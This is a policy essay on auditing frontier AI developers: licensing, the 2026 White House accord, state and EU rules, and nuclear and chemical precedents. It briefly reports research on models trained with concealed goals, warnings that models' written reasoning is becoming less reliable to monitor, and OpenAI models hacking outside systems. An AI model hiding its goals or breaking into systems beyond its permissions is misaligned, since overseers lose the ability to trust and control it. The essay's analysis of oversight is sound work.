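Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. The agency may investigate reported violations, but the law does not require it to inspect audits routinely. A client that has received an undeserved clean report is unlikely to complain. The auditor's employees are more likely to know what happened, and the law protects them from retaliation if they report it. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general.

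Running the register may be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The law lets the agency set fees up to its reasonable costs. If 100 auditors split a $5 million annual cost equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which could drive out small firms.

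Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system where more audits are required or expected. AB 1405 does not itself require any company to be audited.

### How accountants became a licensed profession

Accountants first organized in voluntary societies. In 1854 a society in Edinburgh received a royal charter, and its members began to call themselves chartered accountants, though anyone else could still keep or audit books. New York passed a law in 1896 that created the title of certified public accountant and set an exam for it. Every American state had a similar law by the mid-1920s. In 1933 and 1934, Congress required companies that sold shares to the public to have independent audits, which guaranteed licensed accountants a large market.

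The profession also learned from scandals. In 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets claimed by McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, did not exist. Much of this was stock supposedly held in warehouses that the auditors had never visited. American accountants soon adopted rules requiring auditors to observe the counting of stock and to confirm with customers what they owed.

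| Part of the profession | American accountancy | AI assurance in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | A four-part exam used in every state | Several certificates and no common exam |
| Supervised experience | Usually one or two years | Informal training inside firms |
| Code of ethics | Binding on licensed accountants | A voluntary British code in preparation |
| Discipline | State boards can take away a licence | No general body; California can remove auditors from its register from 2029 |
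| Liability | Clients, and some investors, can sue a careless auditor | Clients can sue under their contracts, but duties to other people are largely unsettled |
| Reserved work | Audits of public companies | Covered audits in California from 2029 |

In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the accountancy body's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, welcomed the British roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, which match principles in ICAEW's own code. ICAEW and DSIT also helped to organise a forum at Imperial College London that tried to sketch practical AI assurance services using lessons from older professions, according to Ralton's *AI Assurance Forum explores practical approaches to third-party AI assurance*.

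Accountancy is less useful as a guide to writing an exam for AI auditors. Accounting examiners can ask how a company should record a lease because accountants have agreed on the answer, but no one has settled how many hours of red-teaming a frontier model needs, so examiners could not fairly ask about it.

A licence does not guarantee honesty. The Arthur Andersen partners who audited Enron were licensed. In 2022, Ernst & Young paid a $100 million penalty after many of its American auditors cheated on licensing exams, including the ethics part.

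### What licensing does to quality and price

Licensing goes further than certification, because it bars people without the qualification from doing the work. *Occupational Licensing* (2015), a White House report, reviewed 12 studies of stricter licensing and found that quality improved in only two. Prices rose by 3% to 16%.

Dentistry is a typical case. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Kleiner and Kudrle compared the dental health of new US Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with tougher licensing rules did not have healthier teeth, but dental care in those states cost more.

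Accountancy shows a similar pattern. American states gradually raised the education required for a licence from about four years of college to five. Barrios (2022), in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*, found that fewer people then entered the profession, and found no evidence in the new accountants' careers that they were better at the job.

Licensing has worked better where many practitioners lacked basic training. Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, studied the midwife licensing laws that American states and cities introduced between 1900 and 1940. The laws reduced maternal deaths by around 7%. Many midwives at the time had no formal training, and doctors already knew that clean hands and instruments prevented fatal infections.

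As in early midwifery, anyone can offer AI assurance, and buyers have trouble telling who is competent. But examiners in AI assurance have no list of practices to teach that is as reliable as midwifery's. Examiners writing a test in January 2026 might well have told candidates to rely on a model's written reasoning, but by December AISI was warning that this was becoming less dependable.

Higher prices would matter most to small companies. A 10% rise would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit at AAL-2, which a frontier developer could easily afford. For frontier work, delay would be a bigger problem than price, because a rule requiring two years of supervised experience could keep out a machine-learning researcher who is ready to test models now. Voluntary certification avoids this delay because buyers can still hire uncertified auditors, but it helps only buyers who know which certificates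 to trust.

### Fellowships and courses

Much of the training for people who study dangerous AI behaviour comes from short programmes run by non-profits and AI companies. In MATS, one of the largest, participants spend about three months on a research project with an experienced mentor.

*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) surveyed people from the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, either for an organisation or independently, and one was working on making AI more capable. Only 46% of the alumni replied, and those with relevant jobs may have been more willing to. If none of those who didn't reply worked in the field, the share would be about 36%. MATS alumni also helped to found Apollo Research.

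Other programmes are shorter or more closely tied to an employer. ARENA, based in London, teaches machine-learning engineering for safety research in about five weeks, including a week on evaluating language models. BlueDot Impact, which runs mostly online courses, reported in 2025 that it had trained more than 5,000 people since 2022 and that about 1,000 of them now worked on making AI go well. Some of those 1,000 might have done so anyway. Anthropic pays fellows to do safety research for several months, and reported that more than 40% of its first group later joined the company.

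These programmes produce evaluators and safety engineers faster than a licensed profession could. But developers can also hire the graduates, and usually pay more than independent evaluators do. The courses also concentrate on research, so a graduate may know how to uncover a model's hidden goal but have no practice in sampling a company's records, interviewing its staff or refusing to soften a report.

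### When AI does part of the audit

AI tools already do work that people used to do, such as red-teaming software, and they did much of the reading in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

Two experiments at Anthropic show how people and AI compared on a harder task in 2025. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams of researchers to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only send the model questions and had no access to its weights or training data. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken and colleagues gave AI agents a similar task. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Models have improved greatly, so today's agents would probably do better.

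Somebody still has to check the tool. Suppose it reads 70,000 messages and flags 2,000. An auditor rereads 300 of the 68,000 it cleared, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong. By the same reasoning as for clean tests, about 680 of the cleared messages could still be important. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten were, the auditor would have to reread about 18,000, which would take 300 hours at a minute each.

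Auditors also have to consider who made the AI tools they use. METR's investigators faced a conflict when they used one of the models under investigation. Using a rival company's model would avoid that conflict but might expose one developer's secrets to another. In Britain, CCAB's *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft from a group of accountancy bodies, reminds accountants that their ethical obligations still apply when they use AI tools.

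If tools halved the labour in each audit, 27 people could do the 20 audits that would otherwise need 53, or the same 53 could do 40 if cheaper audits attracted more buyers. Either way, teams would need fewer people to read documents and run standard tests, and a larger share who can design new tests, question staff and recognise when a tool is wrong.

Beginners usually learn that last skill by doing the routine work. Trainee accountants, for example, spend much of their supervised experience checking invoices and balances. A trainee AI auditor who never reads a raw transcript may not notice when the tool gets one wrong. Firms could have trainees redo a random sample of the tool's work by hand, which would also regularly check the tool's accuracy.

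## Whether these institutions can replace law

California will register AI auditors from 2029, but its registration law does not require developers to hire one. Illinois law requires the largest frontier developers to get an outside audit every year. Six companies have promised President Trump that they will bring in auditors, although no federal law requires it. Most people in this debate agree that outsiders should check frontier developers, but they disagree about whether the government must require these checks and act on the results.

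### Instead of law, alongside it or under it

The Trump administration prefers promises to rules. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The practical case for this approach is that companies can move faster than governments. A company can adopt a new test the week it is invented, while California gave its own agency almost 16 months to publish what a verifier must submit. A misguided promise is also easier to drop than a bad law, which may last for decades.

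Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants both private checks and law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators. It would also let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his proposal would make a developer wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

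The 90-day wait would give assessors time to examine a model before it starts speeding up its developer's research, but they would have to work faster than they have so far. METR's public warning about Anthropic's July models, for example, came after 16 weeks (112 days).

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and can afford a $1 million audit far more easily than a new rival can. But a law that covered only the largest developers would spare new rivals that cost, and the compulsory wait would hold back whichever company had the strongest model, including Anthropic. Self-regulation is open to a similar objection, because companies that write their own standards can favor themselves without having to influence a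 regulator.

Others see private checkers only as a way to carry out law. In Clark and Hadfield's regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome and makes every company buy oversight. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a forum post about New York's law on frontier AI, argues that the statute should first require outside assessments. Officials could then work out the minimum criteria for an adequate assessment, which nobody has yet settled. It also proposes barring developers from using confidentiality agreements to keep findings from regulators, since the findings are useful only if they reach someone with the expertise and authority to act.

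The disagreement matters most when an auditor finds something dangerous. Under self-regulation, the company decides how to respond. Amodei would let the government intervene if the danger was serious enough to justify blocking a training run. Under the forum post's proposal, every such finding would go to a regulator.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed a document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump signed an order the same day telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia (Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang) signed too. webindia123's *Trump-Tech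 czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls will monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. They will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
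3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write standards, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps" one day. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements. A company that breaks its promise therefore faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start".

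The first layer covers models during training, which is an improvement on testing them shortly before release. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that only OpenAI's staff used, and an auditor under the accord could in principle have examined it. The second and fourth layers depend on managers and directors listening. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A report to independent directors may be harder to dismiss, but those directors still answer to the company's owners, not to the public.

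The third layer has drawn the most criticism because the accord does not define a qualified or independent auditor. Desai, whose firm sells such assessments, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in rigour. One might give a team of eight access to its models and records for four months, while the other might pay a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks.

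Eleven days before the signing, the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of evaluators that wrote AEF-1, published a stricter definition in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators that no frontier company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with these companies, and that keep full control over what they write. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an embedded assessor, would probably fail the condition about other business because it is a large customer of Anthropic's programming tool.

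The evaluators have not fully settled the question either. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that no rule about current ties can stop an evaluator from worrying about being invited back.

### Deadlines without a finish date

In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force had adopted its charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

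On 3 December, members of the task force met representatives of the companies and agreed on the first dates. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, took its place in the group. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the commitments:

| What each company will do | By when |
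|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in an auditor from outside | End of December 2026 |
| Make public a plan and timetable for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Finish a minimum set of its own standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping its promises | End of January 2027 |

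The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dates is for publishing a report.

A company has to hire its auditor at least a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would check it against, and the company will write those standards itself. The board committee may then have very little outside evidence when it meets. An audit at AAL-2, where auditors gather most of their own evidence, takes several months. If a company hires its auditor on 31 December and its committee meets on 31 January, the auditor will have at most a month, which is enough for the shortest kind of AAL-1 review.

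OpenAI and Anthropic could probably meet the December deadline without hiring anyone new, since both already use outside assessors. The accord could change more at companies that don't. A company that hires a specialist evaluator that does no other work for it will be making a more serious commitment than one that extends its accountants' contract.

Six competitors agreed to hire outside auditors within about three months of signing the accord, while California may not approve its first verifier before 2028. This speed is the best evidence so far for the administration's approach, although the harder steps come after agreeing to hire an auditor.

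### What state laws compel

Illinois requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit, although the profession of AI auditing hardly exists. When Congress required audits of public companies, accountancy was already a licensed profession.

The shortage of auditors is less of an obstacle than it sounds. If six developers each needed a team of eight for four months, the work would be equivalent to about 16 people working full-time for a year. The lack of agreed criteria is a harder problem, because without them a developer could comply by hiring an auditor who checks very little. The forum post on New York's law reasonably suggests that officials can write the criteria after the duty to be audited exists. Accounting developed partly this way. Auditors tightened their rules on checking inventory only after the McKesson & Robbins fraud, several years after Congress had made audits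 compulsory.

Other states require less. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to use any. New York's RAISE Act still lacks a meaningful system of outside assessment, according to the forum post's title. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary. More requirements may follow. In October, News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluators who would do them.

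New York City's experience shows how little a legal duty can achieve. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that should tell applicants about the tools. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer that kept a manager in the process could conclude that it needed no audit.

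Enforcement was weak as well. The city relied mainly on complaints, but job applicants who never learn that a program rejected them won't know to complain. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### Conformity assessment in Europe

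The European Union's AI Act relies on an older European method of regulating products. The provider of a high-risk AI system must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements, before selling it. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider does this check itself. An outside certifier approved by a national government, called a notified body, is involved mainly when the AI is one of some biometric systems or is part of a product that already needs an outside check, as many medical devices do. If European officials classed the hospital's record-summarising agent as a medical device that needs an outside check, its maker would need a notified body's approval to sell it in the EU.

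Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason was that the private standards bodies the law relies on had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow.

Separate rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Unlike any private assessor, the Commission can demand access to a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order the developer to withdraw the model from the European market.

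A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to show that they comply. For models that may pose the greatest risks, it generally calls for independent outside evaluators, but it excuses a developer that has looked for qualified ones and found none. The scope of this exemption depends on how "qualified" is defined. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of an AI Office workshop on how to define these evaluators' skills and independence.

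| Scheme | Outside check | Must a company take part? | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator that the company chooses | No | Embarrassment |
| California's SB 813 | A verifier approved by the state | No | Very little |
| Connecticut's pilot | One of up to five approved verifiers | No | A weaker position in court |
| Illinois's audit law | A yearly audit | Yes, if it is a major frontier developer | Breaking state law |
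| EU rules for high-risk systems | A notified body for some systems, otherwise none | Yes, once the duties begin | Fines and loss of the European market |

### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Two older industries tried to regulate themselves after frightening accidents, with very different results. The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster. Members of its trade association had to accept codes on pollution, accidents and dealing with neighbours. King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996 to compare each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. They found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other companies. Members also tended to be dirtier than other companies when they joined. The association inspected nobody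 and had not expelled any company for ignoring the codes, so a dirty company could improve its reputation by joining without spending money on cleaner equipment.

Later studies found that membership had mixed effects. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar ones and estimated that membership increased toxic air pollution by about 16%. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, followed nearly 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2005 and estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Neither study was a randomised trial. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and kills its own workers, while most of the harm from air pollution falls on people who live nearby.

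American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company running a commercial reactor joined. About every two years, INPO sends a team of engineers, some borrowed from other operators, to spend a couple of weeks at each plant. It grades the plants, and the operators' chief executives hear one another's results at a private meeting. The industry's property insurer uses the grades in setting premiums.

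Safety improved greatly. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the early 1990s. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became stricter over the same period. It is therefore impossible to tell from these figures alone how much of the improvement came from INPO.

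Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its corporate culture needed major changes and shared its criticism with the rest of the industry, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the NRC had closed the plant.

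Responsible Care and INPO differed in several ways that could explain their different results. INPO's engineers inspected the plants, while Responsible Care relied on its members' own reports. An operator that got a bad grade from INPO also lost money and standing, and INPO was backed by a regulator that could close the plant. The operators had a strong common interest in safety, because another serious accident anywhere might have led the public to demand the closure of every reactor. Rees's title, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

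AI developers share some of that interest, because there are only a few of them and the incidents of 2026 led to calls for laws that would bind them all. But AI companies compete for the same customers, and one may gain business when a rival has a scandal. Nuclear operators at the time mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could share safety lessons freely. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, whereas INPO inspected every operator against the same criteria. The United States has no equivalent of the NRC for AI developers.

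The research on Responsible Care suggests that companies might handle AI risks well by themselves when the harm falls on their own customers. For example, a developer whose agent deletes customers' databases quickly loses business. The developer has less commercial reason to prevent a model from helping a stranger attack a power grid, because the people harmed, like those harmed by air pollution, never dealt with the company.

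### Judging the accord, SB 813 and Illinois

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system of outside assessment can overlook the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. The accord addresses the most consequential risks fairly well, because it names the cyber, biological and chemical dangers that could kill many people and covers models during training. It does worse on the harms that affect people most, because its four layers do not expressly cover discrimination or emotional dependence on chatbots, which people already report. It gives companies no protection from lawsuits, but a completed audit could still help them argue against regulation.

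SB 813 mostly lets verifiers and their clients choose which risks to cover. A verifier could specialise in medical software errors, which would help the hospital, or in something easier to pass. The law is now unlikely to protect companies at the expense of the people they harm, because the Legislature removed the liability shield. It is also the only one of the three schemes here with known rules on how a verifier should explain its redactions.

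Illinois solves the problem of reluctant developers, which the accord and SB 813 avoid, by requiring major frontier developers to be audited. But the requirement would not cover the company that sells the hospital its agent, and an agent can leave out an allergy even when the underlying model works well. Compulsory audits can also produce dishonest reports, as factory audits in Gujarat did.

The accord can also be tested against the request in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter that companies embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree. The accord requires only one auditor, so a developer that wanted an uncritical report would have an obvious reason not to hire more.

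### What private institutions cannot do

A private assessor cannot stop a release. It can publish a warning, refuse a certificate or resign, any of which may persuade a company to wait. An insurer can withdraw its cover, which might stop a small company whose customers demand insurance. But a frontier developer that expects to earn billions of dollars from a new model can release it despite a bad report. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure that the company fixes problems, but if they go unfixed, the auditor has nobody with legal authority to turn to. By contrast, the NRC could close Peach Bottom, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. Amodei's proposal would give the American government a comparable power over training.

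Private institutions also cannot bind a company that declines to take part. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. The most careless company has the most to fear from an audit, so it has the most reason to stay out. In a hypothetical industry, five careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a sixth, careless one has a 1% chance, for a total of about 1.5%. If audits halve the risk at the five careful companies, the total falls to 1.25%, but if an audit halves the risk only at the careless company, it falls to 1%. In this example, a law that reached only the careless company would reduce the risk twice as much as a voluntary scheme that reached the other five.

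A national law has a similar weakness, because it cannot easily bind a developer abroad. But it can set conditions for selling in the country, as the EU does, and governments can make agreements with one another that private auditors cannot.

The hardest question for a private institution is how much risk the public should bear. Auditors can estimate, with difficulty, the chance that a model will help somebody carry out an attack. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that experts cannot easily predict how people will use AI systems, and agree little on which risks matter most or how they might arise. But even a perfect estimate would not settle whether a 0.1% chance of disaster was acceptable in return for faster medical research. Auditors, insurers and chief executives have no special claim to make that choice for other people.

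Public bodies have set limits on acceptable risk before. In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already faced. Engineers could argue about whether a plant met the goal, but the NRC, a public agency, had chosen and published the number under a law passed by Congress. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could then cite that public goal when it pressed operators to do better.

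Nobody has set such a number for frontier AI in the United States. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who finds that risk too high can decline to buy the shares, but people outside the company have no similar way to refuse the risk. Under the accord, each company will write its own minimum standards by 31 January, and its outside auditor will have no public limit to compare them with.
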